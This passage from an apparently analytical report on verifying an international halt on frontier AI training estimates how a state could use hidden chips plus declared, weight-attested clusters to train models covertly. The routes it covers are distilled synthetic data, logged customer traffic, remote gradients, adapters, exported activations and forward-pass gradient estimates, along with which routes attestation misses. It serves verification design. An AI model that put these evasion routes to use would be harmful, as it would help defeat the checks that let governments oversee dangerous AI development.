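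The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is more optimistic. It proposes "Plan A", a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligent AI until 2040. Its 80% confidence interval for the unmonitored share of the world's compute goes as low as 0.1%. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, gives a less favourable figure in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He writes that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because large data centres are hard to hide and sales records would lead to the rest. A covert project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Help from declared clusters could shorten that time, at least for the reinforcement learning involved.

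The next table applies the formula to these shares, with g = 0.8 and no selection. It gives the training pace as a percentage of what the state could achieve by training openly on all its chips.

| Hidden share of compute | Hidden site alone | With help, e = 0.5 | With help, e = 1 | Share of declared compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 37.5% | 75% | 71% |
| 5% | 5% | 12.5% | 25% | 21% |
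| 1.5% | 1.5% | 3.75% | 7.5% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.25% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

If only 0.1% of compute is hidden, training stays very slow even with help. But the help would take up only 0.4% of the declared compute, which inspectors could easily overlook.

One assessor of Plan A used the 0.1% figure to set a target for verification: making training on monitored chips 1,000 times slower. If a share h of the compute is hidden and checks slow training on the rest by a factor S, the combined pace is about h + (1 − h)/S. With h at 0.1%, a thousandfold slowdown leaves 0.2% of the original pace. A ten-thousandfold slowdown leaves 0.11%, which is hardly better, because the hidden chips then do most of the training. With h at 5%, the same reasoning would give a target slowdown of only about 20 times.

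This calculation treats the hidden and monitored chips as separate. If the monitored chips can supply useful attempts, the hidden 0.1% might train at a pace of up to 0.5%, even when the monitored chips do no training. A target for slowing training on monitored hardware therefore needs a second target for how much that hardware can help training elsewhere.

Estimates of chip smuggling suggest how hard it would be to count chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.) The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use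 remotely together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

These chips evaded American export controls, but no treaty inspectors were looking for them, and many could be in data centres that the Chinese government would readily declare. So the figures don't mean that a third or half of China's compute would stay hidden, though they suggest that sales records are a weak basis for tracing chips. Epoch AI's low and high estimates differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, while 5% of China's total would be only about 100,000.

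Auditors would be somewhat uncertain even about how companies use the chips they know about. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that auditors could limit the error in companies' reports of their compute use to about 6%, even if the companies tried to mislead them. That figure covers only known chips, so any chips the auditors had missed would add to the error.

### Whether the hidden site could hold a frontier model

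A hidden site has to fit the whole model, its gradients and its optimiser state in memory, however much generation it outsources. It also still has to run the training updates, which need the most memory. When Xu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on eight chips, updates ran out of memory above 32 attempts per chip, while generation kept getting more efficient up to 512.

An appendix to Clymer's essay gives rough estimates of how many chips one copy of a model occupies during training. A model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, takes 1,024 chips, and one with about 2 trillion takes 4,096. These figures are for efficient layouts, and training is possible with fewer chips. At a typical 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimiser state, the 671-billion-parameter model needs 10.7 terabytes, which would fit on about 135 chips with 80 gigabytes each,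 not counting activations.

A state could probably hide enough chips for this. Plan A's scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, with about 500,000 of them (0.25%) in a covert Chinese project. At Clymer's figure of 4,096 chips per copy, that is enough for more than 100 copies of the 2-trillion-parameter model. The hidden site in the invented example has 5,000 chips, enough for one copy. A site with a few hundred chips would have to use a slow layout, train a smaller model, or train only an adapter, as Xu and colleagues did in their single-chip tests.

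The size of each site may matter more than their combined size. A state that scatters its hidden chips in small groups to avoid detection has to link them over slow connections, and weight updates need far more communication than generation does. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), Alexander notes that the largest successful training run spread over many locations reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. The essay also cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, far too many for a state to enlist in secret.

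## How can the output of an unchanged model train a different model?

In reinforcement learning, a frozen model's attempts become less useful as the model being trained changes, because the trainer needs attempts from something close to the current model. Supervised training teaches a model to predict fixed text, so the text's age and origin matter much less. A declared cluster could generate synthetic data for months without changing any weights, and a hidden site could train on it at any later time.

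Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually stronger.

### What the cluster could write

The most direct kind of output is a worked answer. The teacher receives a maths problem and writes out its reasoning, called a reasoning trace, followed by the solution. The student learns to reproduce both.

The cluster could also rewrite web pages for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of general text. With a suitable prompt, the cluster's model could turn a rambling forum thread about car repair into clear questions and answers, taking the facts from the thread and changing only their form.

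A declared cluster could also write tasks, such as programming exercises with unit tests, for the hidden site to use in its own reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model of that name, concludes that reinforcement learning depends on hard questions, a reliable way of checking answers and enough compute. The declared cluster could supply the questions and often the checks.

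The model can grade documents or pick the better of two answers, and the resulting labels and rankings take up very little space. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, suggests having a model assess every document in a training set so that developers can discard the poor ones. The web documents used in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) average 1,243 tokens each. At one byte per grade, the grades for a trillion tokens of such documents would take up less than a gigabyte.

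Finally, the cluster could send out the model's probabilities for every possible next token, not only the token the software picks, and a student model can learn from all of them.

### Learning from text or from probabilities

When a student learns from text, training minimises

L_text(θ) = −(1/T) Σ_t log p_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here x is the prompt, y_t is the t-th of the T tokens in the teacher's answer, y_<t is all the tokens before it, and p_θ is the student's probability. The loss is low when the student gives a high probability to each of the teacher's tokens.

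When it learns from probabilities, training minimises

L_prob(θ) = (1/T) Σ_t Σ_v q(v | x, y_<t) log [q(v | x, y_<t) / p_θ(v | x, y_<t)]

where q is the teacher's probability and the inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. This loss is zero when the two models agree completely.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives 90% to Canberra, 8% to Sydney and 2% to Melbourne, while the student gives 50%, 30% and 20%. If the teacher writes "Canberra", the text loss for that token is −log 0.5 = 0.69, and it trains the student only to make Canberra more likely. The probability loss is 0.38, and it also trains the student to make Sydney four times as likely as Melbourne.

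With enough samples, the student learns the same thing from text as from the probabilities, because the teacher picks each token in proportion to its probability. On average, the two losses differ only by a term that does not depend on θ. The student needs fewer tokens when it trains on probabilities, but each token takes far more data to send. One of R1's distilled students has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, according to *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026). At two bytes per probability, the full list takes 304 kilobytes for each token of text, about 152,000 times as much as the token itself at two bytes. Sending only the 20 most likely tokens, with three bytes to identify each and two for its probability, would take 100 bytes, or 50 times as much as the text.

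An operator could avoid sending any of this, because a hidden site with a copy of the frozen weights can recompute the probabilities from the text, as with rollouts. By a common rule of thumb, a forward pass takes 2 operations per parameter for each token, and training takes 6. If teacher and student are the same size, recomputing the probabilities would add about a third to the compute needed to train the student. Even if a verifier confirmed that only text left the cluster, the student could be learning from full probabilities.

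### What R1's answers taught smaller models

DeepSeek used R1 to generate 800,000 samples, then used them to fine-tune six open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each model was trained on the data two or three times, without reinforcement learning. The table compares four of these fine-tuned models with R1, an older OpenAI model, and a model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. MATH-500 is a set of maths problems, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

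| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | The teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 65.9% |
| Llama, 70 billion | Distilled from R1 | 70.0% | 94.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | Distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | Reinforcement learning alone | 47.0% | 91.6% | 40.2% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Distilled from R1 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 37.6% |
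| Qwen, 1.5 billion | Distilled from R1 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | OpenAI's own | 9.3% | 74.6% | 32.9% |

The two 32-billion-parameter models started from the same base. One scored 47.0% on the AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, while the other scored 72.6% after being trained to copy R1's answers. This comparison doesn't count the training of R1 itself. That is reasonable under a halt on training, because the operator would have trained the declared model before the agreement began.

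DeepSeek used 5,000 chip-hours to make the fine-tuning data, out of 147,000 for the whole R1 project. A cluster of 1,000 such chips would need five hours. R1 averaged 8,793 reasoning tokens on a set of competition maths problems. If all 800,000 samples were that long, the dataset would contain about 7 billion tokens and take up 14 gigabytes. Training the 32-billion-parameter student on it three times would take about 4 × 10²¹ operations, excluding the base model's training. That is 1/250 of the 10²⁴ limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

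Much smaller datasets can work too. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) describes fine-tuning the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base on R1's answers to the 920 AIME problems set between 1983 and 2023. On several maths competitions, the resulting model beat existing models trained by reinforcement learning alone. The 920 examples probably taught it to reason at length with what it already knew, rather than much new mathematics. If so, a hidden site would still need a strong base model.

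### Rewritten text for pretraining

DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, tested rewriting on a larger scale in *BeyondWeb* (2025). It trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on mixtures of 60% ordinary web text and 40% synthetic text. After 180 billion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 63.7% on 14 benchmarks, 7.1 points above a model trained on web text alone. It reached that model's final score after only 23.2 billion tokens, 7.7 times faster.

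The comparison probably overstates what rewriting itself contributes, because the web text was lightly filtered, whereas DatologyAI rewrote pages it had already selected for quality. The speed-up over Nemotron-Synth, a public dataset of rewritten text, was 2.7 times. DatologyAI also sells this kind of data preparation.

Synthetic text can make up a large share of a training set. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares mixtures containing 33%, 67% and 100% synthetic text. Nemotron-Synth has 1.5 trillion tokens. *BeyondWeb* lists Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers report substantial use of rewriting or clear gains from it. But developers can pretrain a model without adding synthetic text. DeepSeek used only web pages and e-books for the base model of DeepSeek-V3, on which it built R1, although it found that some of the pages contained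 many answers written by OpenAI's models.

Rewriting helps most when real text is scarce. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, trained models with 0.4 to 2 billion parameters on a tenth of the text that a standard rule recommends. Developers usually repeat the text when they have too little. Rewriting it instead gave the equivalent of 3.4 to 5.2 times as many tokens as repetition, and the two larger models did better than models trained on an equivalent amount of fresh text. A frozen cluster could not use the whole method, because Yu and Xiong trained their rewriting models by reinforcement learning and updated them whenever the model being trained on their output stopped improving. Sound attestation would detect those updates.

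A hidden site would probably gain little by having a declared cluster do its rewriting, because a small model can do the work. DatologyAI found that rewriters with 8 billion parameters gave only marginally better results than ones with 3 billion. By the rule of thumb above, a 3-billion-parameter rewriter uses 6 billion operations per token. Training a model like DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, takes 222 billion operations per token. If 40% of the training text is synthetic, rewriting adds about 1% to the computation. Even if rewriting used the chips ten times less efficiently than training, it would add only 11%, and the hidden site could do it alone. The site could also download a public dataset and skip the rewriting.

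### Can the student pass its teacher?

All of R1's distilled students scored below R1 in maths and coding. They were much smaller than R1, so this doesn't show that a student can't outperform its teacher. But a student that copies everything the teacher writes will learn its mistakes too, and DeepSeek concluded that advancing further may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

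Filtering solutions with a checker can raise this limit. R1 solved 79.8% of the 2024 AIME problems on a single try, but 90.0% at least once in 64 tries. Keeping only the correct solutions lets the student train on answers to problems the teacher usually gets wrong. Without a checker, taking the most common answer among the 64 raised R1's score to 86.7%. As with rollouts, neither approach helps with problems the model never solves.

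*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this in DeepSeek's own training pipeline. DeepSeek had an intermediate version of R1 attempt many problems, discarded the bad attempts, and fine-tuned the original base model on the rest, along with some data unrelated to reasoning. The resulting model scored 78.1% on the AIME, compared with 74.0% for the intermediate version. It was one point better on LiveCodeBench and half a point worse on MATH-500. Four points on the AIME is roughly one problem out of 30, so the resulting model seems to have matched the intermediate version, which was the same size.

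Filtering also makes it more valuable to outsource generation, because the teacher must generate many more tokens than the student trains on. Suppose the teacher and student are the same size and one answer in ten passes the checker. Generation then takes 20 operations per parameter for every token kept, while training takes 6 per pass. If the student trains on the data once, generation is 77% of the work, and moving it to a declared cluster would make the hidden site 4.3 times as fast. With three passes, as in some of DeepSeek's fine-tuning, the factor would be 2.1. These gains are similar to those from outsourcing rollouts, and the data stays usable as the student's weights change.

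Ord suggests that developers could repeat the process by letting a model think for longer or make many attempts, training a new model to match the improved results directly, and then doing the same with the new model. The Go program AlphaGo Zero improved this way over 40 days and 29 million games against itself. By the end, it played at a professional level even without searching ahead. In October 2025, Ord wrote that the method might also work for language models, but that the gains could level off quickly.

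Weight attestation would limit a declared cluster to the first round of this process. The second round requires running the new model, which the cluster could not load without changing the attested hash. The hidden site would have to generate the data for later rounds on its own chips.

Repeated training on unfiltered output can also cause model collapse, in which successive models lose variety. If a fact appears in one document out of 1,000, a sample of 1,000 generated documents has a 37% chance of missing it. A student trained only on that sample would not learn the fact or pass it on to the next student, but it would still pass on the errors it learned. *BeyondWeb* describes text written from scratch as especially prone to collapse. Rewriting real documents is safer because they keep bringing back rare material, and Yu and Xiong saw no collapse in their experiments. The training mixtures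 in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* also include the original documents with the rewritten ones.

Model collapse would do little to protect a treaty. The teacher model on the declared cluster is frozen and never trains on its own output, so it supplies only one generation of synthetic text. The hidden site can also filter that text and mix in real text.

### A trillion tokens in 28 hours

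Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* that a chip running R1 can write on the order of 10,000 tokens per second or fewer, and that a token takes up about two bytes. At 10,000 tokens per second each, 1,000 chips would write a trillion tokens in about 28 hours. Those tokens would take up about 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

A trillion tokens is over 140 times the estimated size of R1's distillation dataset, but only 7% of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. The same 1,000 chips would need about a week to generate 40% of a pretraining set that large.

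Long reasoning traces would take more time to generate. If R1's dataset did contain 7 billion tokens, DeepSeek's 5,000 chip-hours on older hardware produced about 400 tokens per second per chip, not counting the bad answers it discarded. At that rate, 1,000 chips would need 29 days to generate a trillion tokens. A state that diverted 20,000 chips, as in the earlier example of outsourced rollouts, would need 35 hours.

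Filtering need not increase the amount of data that leaves the cluster. If the operator checks the answers on site and keeps one in ten, the chips have to generate 10 trillion tokens, but only 2 terabytes leave.

### The dispute over Chinese distillation

Companies already train models on the output of other companies' models, and the United States and China disagree about whether this is legitimate. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024. It describes distillation as the core of these companies' strategy, but accepts that the technique is legitimate in research generally.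 According to the agencies, the companies hid the requests by spreading them across cloud providers, resellers and shared subscriptions.

The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the original R1. The agencies may mean later versions of those models. DeepSeek has said that it added no synthetic data to V3's pretraining, but that leaves open what it did in later stages of training.

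Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach was attractive because it got repeated use out of one expensive query.

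American officials raised the issue of distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting in cases of intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. The official also said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

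The quantities fit the second view somewhat better. Several billion tokens is comparable to the dataset that turned ordinary open models into strong reasoners, so the alleged campaigns could have made a real difference to fine-tuning. But even 10 billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of V3's pretraining data. The companies still had to build strong base models, and these figures don't suggest that they did so mainly with output from American models.

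A state could do much more with its own declared cluster than the Chinese companies in this dispute could do. The companies had to get their tokens through proxies and shared accounts while the model's owner tried to stop them. A state running its own model would face no such resistance, and at the upper-end rate, 1,000 chips could generate 10 billion tokens in 17 minutes.

### Ordinary requests with a different later use

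Weight attestation helps least against this route because the cluster does exactly what its operator declared, holding only the approved model in memory and running no backward pass. A dataset of worked answers stays useful, unlike a frozen model's rollouts, and the hidden site never has to send anything back to the cluster.

The requests can look ordinary too, because paying customers also ask models to solve problems, write code with tests, summarise documents and grade essays. An inspector who could read every prompt might notice 800,000 competition problems arriving in one afternoon, but an operator could spread them over several months of normal traffic.

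The operator may not need to send any extra requests to generate training data. A large service answers millions of real questions a day, and its logs contain the prompts, the answers and often some sign of whether the customer was satisfied. If the operator copies those logs to a hidden site, the same computation has served a customer and produced training data. Inspecting the cluster at the time could not distinguish the two purposes, because the operator might not decide to train on the logs until a year later. A verifier would have to track the outputs after they leave the cluster, or find signs of them in the model trained on them.

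## Can a cluster compute gradients for a remote model while its weights stay fixed?

Rollouts and synthetic text come from forward passes, so a cluster that supplies them is only running inference. An ordinary gradient also requires a backward pass, which a service that answers customers has no reason to run. A cluster could still run backward passes all day without changing the hash of its weights, provided that a hidden site takes the optimiser steps.

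### What the backward pass adds

The backward pass works through the model from the last layer to the first. At each layer, it combines the layer's weights, the intermediate results of the forward pass and an error signal from the layer above. This gives the gradient for that layer's weights and an error signal for the layer below. Training performs 6 operations per parameter for each token, 4 of them in the backward pass. The chips also have to keep intermediate results that inference would discard.

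Version (a) of weight attestation, which covers only the declared weight file, would not detect any of this. Version (b) rules out any other model in memory, but a gradient is not a model, so (b) technically allows it too. Inspectors who accounted for the whole memory would still have a fair chance of noticing the gradient computation. Sarbakysh and Moskvin put the gradient of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, at about 1.34 terabytes with two bytes per number. The weights take up just as much memory at that precision. An operator could avoid holding the whole gradient at once by sending off each layer's gradient as soon as it was ready, but the stored intermediate results would remain in memory.

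### A gradient fits only the weights it came from

A gradient is useful to the hidden site only if the cluster computed it at the site's current weights, or close to them. In the toy model from the first section, where the correct weight is 3, the first step moves the hidden site's copy from 2 to 2.18. The gradient at 2.18 is −14.76, but the declared cluster still has w = 2, so it computes −18 at every step. After five steps, the hidden site's copy has reached 2.9. After twelve, it is at 4.16 and outputs 12.48, which is further from the correct answer of 9 than its original output of 6.

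Fresh training data doesn't solve this. Suppose the cluster computes gradients g₁ to g_k on k different batches, all at the frozen weights θ₀, and the hidden site applies them in turn:

θ_k = θ₀ − η(g₁ + … + g_k)

A single step on all k batches combined, with a learning rate k times as large, would produce exactly the same weights as k separate steps whose gradients were all computed at the same fixed weights. So a frozen cluster can contribute to only one step, though it can make that step very accurate by averaging over an enormous batch. The hidden model also has to start as a copy of the declared model, because a gradient has one entry for each weight of a particular model.

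Rollouts tolerate delay much better than gradients do, because the hidden site computes the gradient from the rollouts with its current weights. A gradient sent by the cluster was already computed with the old weights.

### Why one huge step cannot replace thousands

A large declared cluster could average its gradient over billions of examples, so the value of this route depends on how far a bigger batch can make up for fewer steps. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, model the amount of data D that a run needs to reach a given loss as

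D = D_min (1 + B/B_crit)

where B is the batch size, D_min is the amount of data that would be enough with very small batches, and B_crit is the critical batch size. Dividing by B gives the number of steps:

K = K_min (1 + B_crit/B), with K_min = D_min/B_crit

Doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps when the batch is far below the critical size, but when it is far above, doubling saves almost no steps and nearly doubles the data needed. The figures in *Power Lines* imply a K_min of about 5,600 for a model with 3.3 billion parameters.

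| Batch size, relative to critical | Data needed, relative to minimum | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 61,600 |
| 1 | 2 | 11,200 |
| 10 | 11 | 6,160 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 5,606 |

The critical batch size grows with the amount of training data. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) found the same in models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, and found that model size had little effect. But Clymer notes that the critical batch size grows more slowly than developers are scaling up training, which suggests that larger runs will need at least as many steps. Clymer estimates that strong performance takes at least thousands of sequential steps.

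The formula has a known flaw. It implies that the most data-efficient batch is the smallest possible one, while in practice very small batches waste data with AdamW, a common optimiser. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, proposes a law that avoids this:

L = E + a/N^α + b/M^β + c/K^γ

Here N is the number of parameters, M is the batch size in tokens, K is the number of steps, and the remaining symbols are constants that Schaipp fitted to existing training runs. A larger batch shrinks only the term with M. When K = 1, the last term equals c, its largest possible value, however big the batch is. For 100 billion tokens of data, Schaipp's fit puts the best batch at about 1.1 million tokens, or about 89,000 steps. The law predicts losses poorly at the edges of the data it was fitted to, and a single step is far beyond those edges, so it can't reliably predict how badly a one-step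 run would do. But it supports the same conclusion about batch size.

Fine-tuning needs fewer steps than pretraining, though even the smallest AReaL run described earlier took 250. If the agreement lets the operator load new weights from time to time, each load from the hidden run would let the cluster contribute to one more step. At one load per day, a run of 5,600 steps would take more than 15 years. Daily loading might be enough to keep rollouts useful, so a limit on loading would restrict gradients far more than rollouts. Low-communication training methods let each site take many optimiser steps between exchanges, but taking those steps on a declared cluster would change its weights and therefore the hash.

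### Adapters and learned prompts

Adapters partly escape this limit because the weights that change are not the attested ones. In a widely used design called LoRA, each weight matrix M₀, with m rows and n columns, stays frozen. Training changes only two thin matrices beside it:

M = M₀ + ABᵀ

Adapter matrix A has m rows, B has n rows, and both have r columns. As Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, this reduces the number of trainable weights from mn to r(m + n). For a square matrix 4,096 wide and r = 16, the number falls from 16.8 million to 131,072, a factor of 128. Computing the gradient still requires a backward pass, because the error signal has to travel back through the frozen layers to reach the adapters in lower layers. But the gradient that leaves the cluster has entries only for the adapter.

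An adapter can go through thousands of training steps while the main weights stay the same. The cluster needs the current adapter for each step, so it must either take the optimiser steps itself or receive a new adapter from the hidden site every time. Either way, the adapter is in the cluster's memory, where only version (b) covers it and inspectors would have to find it. Finding it is harder if the operator also serves customers' own adapters. Inference software such as vLLM can already run many adapters on one set of main weights, and the verifier would need an approved hash for each.

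A learned prompt can be even smaller. It is a series of vectors that the model receives at the start of its input in place of words, and training adjusts these vectors without changing any weights. A hundred vectors of 4,096 numbers take up 819 kilobytes at two bytes per number. In a variant called prefix tuning, the trained vectors have the same form as the cache that the model keeps for text it has already processed. Version (b) should exclude them because they serve the same purpose as an adapter, but in memory they would look much like the cache from an ordinary request. An operator could also search for better wording instead of better vectors, which would produce plain text that weight attestation doesn't cover.

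These methods adapt the declared model, and their output works only with a copy of that model's weights. They might be enough for a state that wanted a better coding agent, but not for one that wanted to build a larger model.

### Exported activations

A fixed model can also help train another through its activations, the intermediate results of a forward pass. The hidden site could train a student to reproduce the teacher's activations as well as its text. It could also build new layers on top of the frozen model. The cluster would run training data through its model and send out the activations from a late layer, and the site would train the new layers to make better predictions from them. The cluster would run only forward passes, because the frozen layers don't change and so need no error signal from the site. The activations for a given text also stay the same, so the site can reuse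 them repeatedly.

A cluster that did this would pass both versions of attestation, since it holds only the declared model and never alters it. However, the operator would have to transfer a lot of data. In a model 4,096 wide, such as Qwen3-8B, the activations from one layer take 8,192 bytes per token, about 4,000 times as much as the token itself. For a dataset of 7 billion tokens, the estimated size of R1's distillation set, the activations would take 57 terabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the text. As with token probabilities, the site could recompute the activations from the text, which would probably be easier unless its chips were very scarce.

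### Gradient estimates from forward passes alone

It is possible to estimate a gradient without a backward pass by moving all the weights slightly in a random direction and seeing how the error changes. Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, used this idea in a method called MeZO. It tests two points on opposite sides of the current weights:

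ĝ = z × [L(θ + εz) − L(θ − εz)] / 2ε

Here z is a random direction with one entry for each weight, ε is a small number, and computing each L takes one forward pass over the batch. With z = 1 and ε = 0.1, the toy model's error is 7.29 at w = 2.1 and 10.89 at w = 1.9. The difference divided by 0.2 is −18, which exactly matches the gradient from the backward pass.

The toy model has only one direction to test, but a real model has billions of weights, and each pair of forward passes measures the slope along just one random direction. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) calculates how noisy the average of N such estimates is, assuming that the model's error changes linearly over small distances. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, the average's expected squared error is roughly mn/N times the squared size of the true gradient. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix therefore needs nearly 17 million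 directions before the noise is as small as the gradient. In a test on blocks of 16 × 16 weights, the average of 8,192 directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.98 with the true gradient (1 would mean the same direction). By the formula, the larger matrix would need more than 400 million directions to reach the same accuracy.

Despite this noise, the method works for some kinds of fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues report results comparable to ordinary fine-tuning on multiple tasks, while cutting memory use by up to 12 times and chip-hours by up to half. They attribute this partly to pretraining, which leaves the model needing only modest changes. In *OAT-Rephrase* (2025), which adapts training data for such methods, MeZO came within one percentage point of full fine-tuning on 7 of 11 tasks. The refinement in *AdaMeZO* (2026) raised average accuracy by another 1.2 points on a model with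 350 million parameters and 1.7 points on one with 1.3 billion. Many of the tasks in that work are simple, such as judging whether a sentence is positive, so the results are weak evidence about training a model to write software.

MeZO needs no more memory than inference, so memory use would not reveal it. But it shifts the weights in place, first in one direction and then in the opposite one, before restoring them. A hash taken during either forward pass would not match the hash of the original weights, even though no optimiser step had occurred. Requiring that the weights never change therefore rules out MeZO in its usual form, but occasional snapshots could miss the changes.

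Forward-mode differentiation, which Baydin and colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2022, does not change the weights at all. Alongside each intermediate result, the software calculates how fast that result would change if the weights moved in direction z. One pass gives the exact slope along that direction, ∇L·z. Multiplying this slope by z gives an estimate of the gradient that is right on average. The estimate is still very noisy in a large model, because each pass covers only one direction. A cluster using this method would pass both (a) and (b).

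### Evolution strategies for language models

Evolution strategies test many random changes to a model and combine them according to how well each one scores. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied this to all the weights of models with up to 8 billion parameters. In each round they created 30 variants by adding random noise ε_n to the weights, gave each variant a normalised score R_n on a set of tasks, and updated the model:

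θ ← θ + (α/30) Σ R_n ε_n

where α is the learning rate. They tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The table compares the results with the best of three reinforcement-learning set-ups, which used PPO (an older algorithm) or GRPO.

| Model | Before training | Best reinforcement learning | Evolution strategies |
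|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Qiu and colleagues tuned the settings for each reinforcement-learning run but used the same settings for every evolution-strategies run, which makes the comparison more impressive. Countdown is a narrow task, though, and success on it doesn't show that evolution strategies could replace reinforcement learning more generally.

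The software adds the noise to the weights in place, tests the variant and then subtracts the same noise. The cluster would therefore hold altered weights much of the time. Rounding could also prevent the subtraction from restoring the weights exactly, and one changed bit is enough to change their hash.

EGGROLL, the method that Sarkar and colleagues developed, leaves the main weights untouched while it tests variants. Each random change has the same low-rank form as a LoRA adapter, so the software can calculate its effect separately:

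(M + σE)u = Mu + (σ/√r) A(Bᵀu)

Here u is the input to the layer, E is the random change and σ sets its size. All the variants share the same M, and the chips recreate A and B from a random seed whenever they need them. In Sarkar and colleagues' tests, this method ran at up to 91% of the speed of plain inference. Version (a) would detect nothing while the variants are being tested. Version (b) forbids the variants in principle, since each random change is a small adapter, but each adapter needs to exist only briefly.

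Sarkar and colleagues also used EGGROLL to pretrain a small language model from scratch, with 6 layers and a width of 256. At the largest setting, more than a million variants shared a batch of 16 pieces of text. The model reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a model of a different design that they trained with backward passes. They found that pretraining needed very many variants, and concluded that two-point methods like MeZO are unsuitable for it. A frontier model would need far more computation, and nobody has shown that EGGROLL remains practical at that scale.

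For fine-tuning, there is evidence from larger models. Kaya and Hashemi reduced the computation EGGROLL needs by testing each random change once instead of twice and comparing its score with the average of the others. On a 14-billion-parameter model, this allowed about 523 updates instead of 200 in roughly 29 hours on two chips, and raised accuracy on the MATH-500 problems from 44.7% to 52.8%. They compared their method with the original EGGROLL, so this doesn't show how either compares with ordinary reinforcement learning. Results also depended heavily on the size of the random changes. In tests on smaller models, making the changes four times larger cut the average score by at least 70%.

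### From terabytes to a few bytes

The amount of data that must leave the cluster varies enormously. The adapter figure below assumes that every matrix in the 671-billion-parameter model is 4,096 wide and has an adapter with r = 16. The last two rows assume four bytes per number and random seeds that both sites agreed on beforehand.

| What the cluster sends | Size |
|---|---|
| Full gradient for 671 billion parameters | 1.34 terabytes per update |
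| The same gradient, compressed 100 times | 13 gigabytes per update |
| Gradient for adapters on every matrix | About 10 gigabytes per update |
| Activations from one layer, 4,096 wide | 8 kilobytes per token |
| Scores for 30 variants | 120 bytes per update |
| Two-point estimate for one direction | 4 bytes per update |

Clymer estimates that compressing gradients about 100 times does little harm to training. In principle, the limit is much higher. Anyone with the weights and the training data can compute the gradient, so it never contains more information than the data. Clymer suggests that this might allow compression by a factor of around a million. But sending the data instead of the gradient would force the hidden site to repeat the computation it wanted to hand over.

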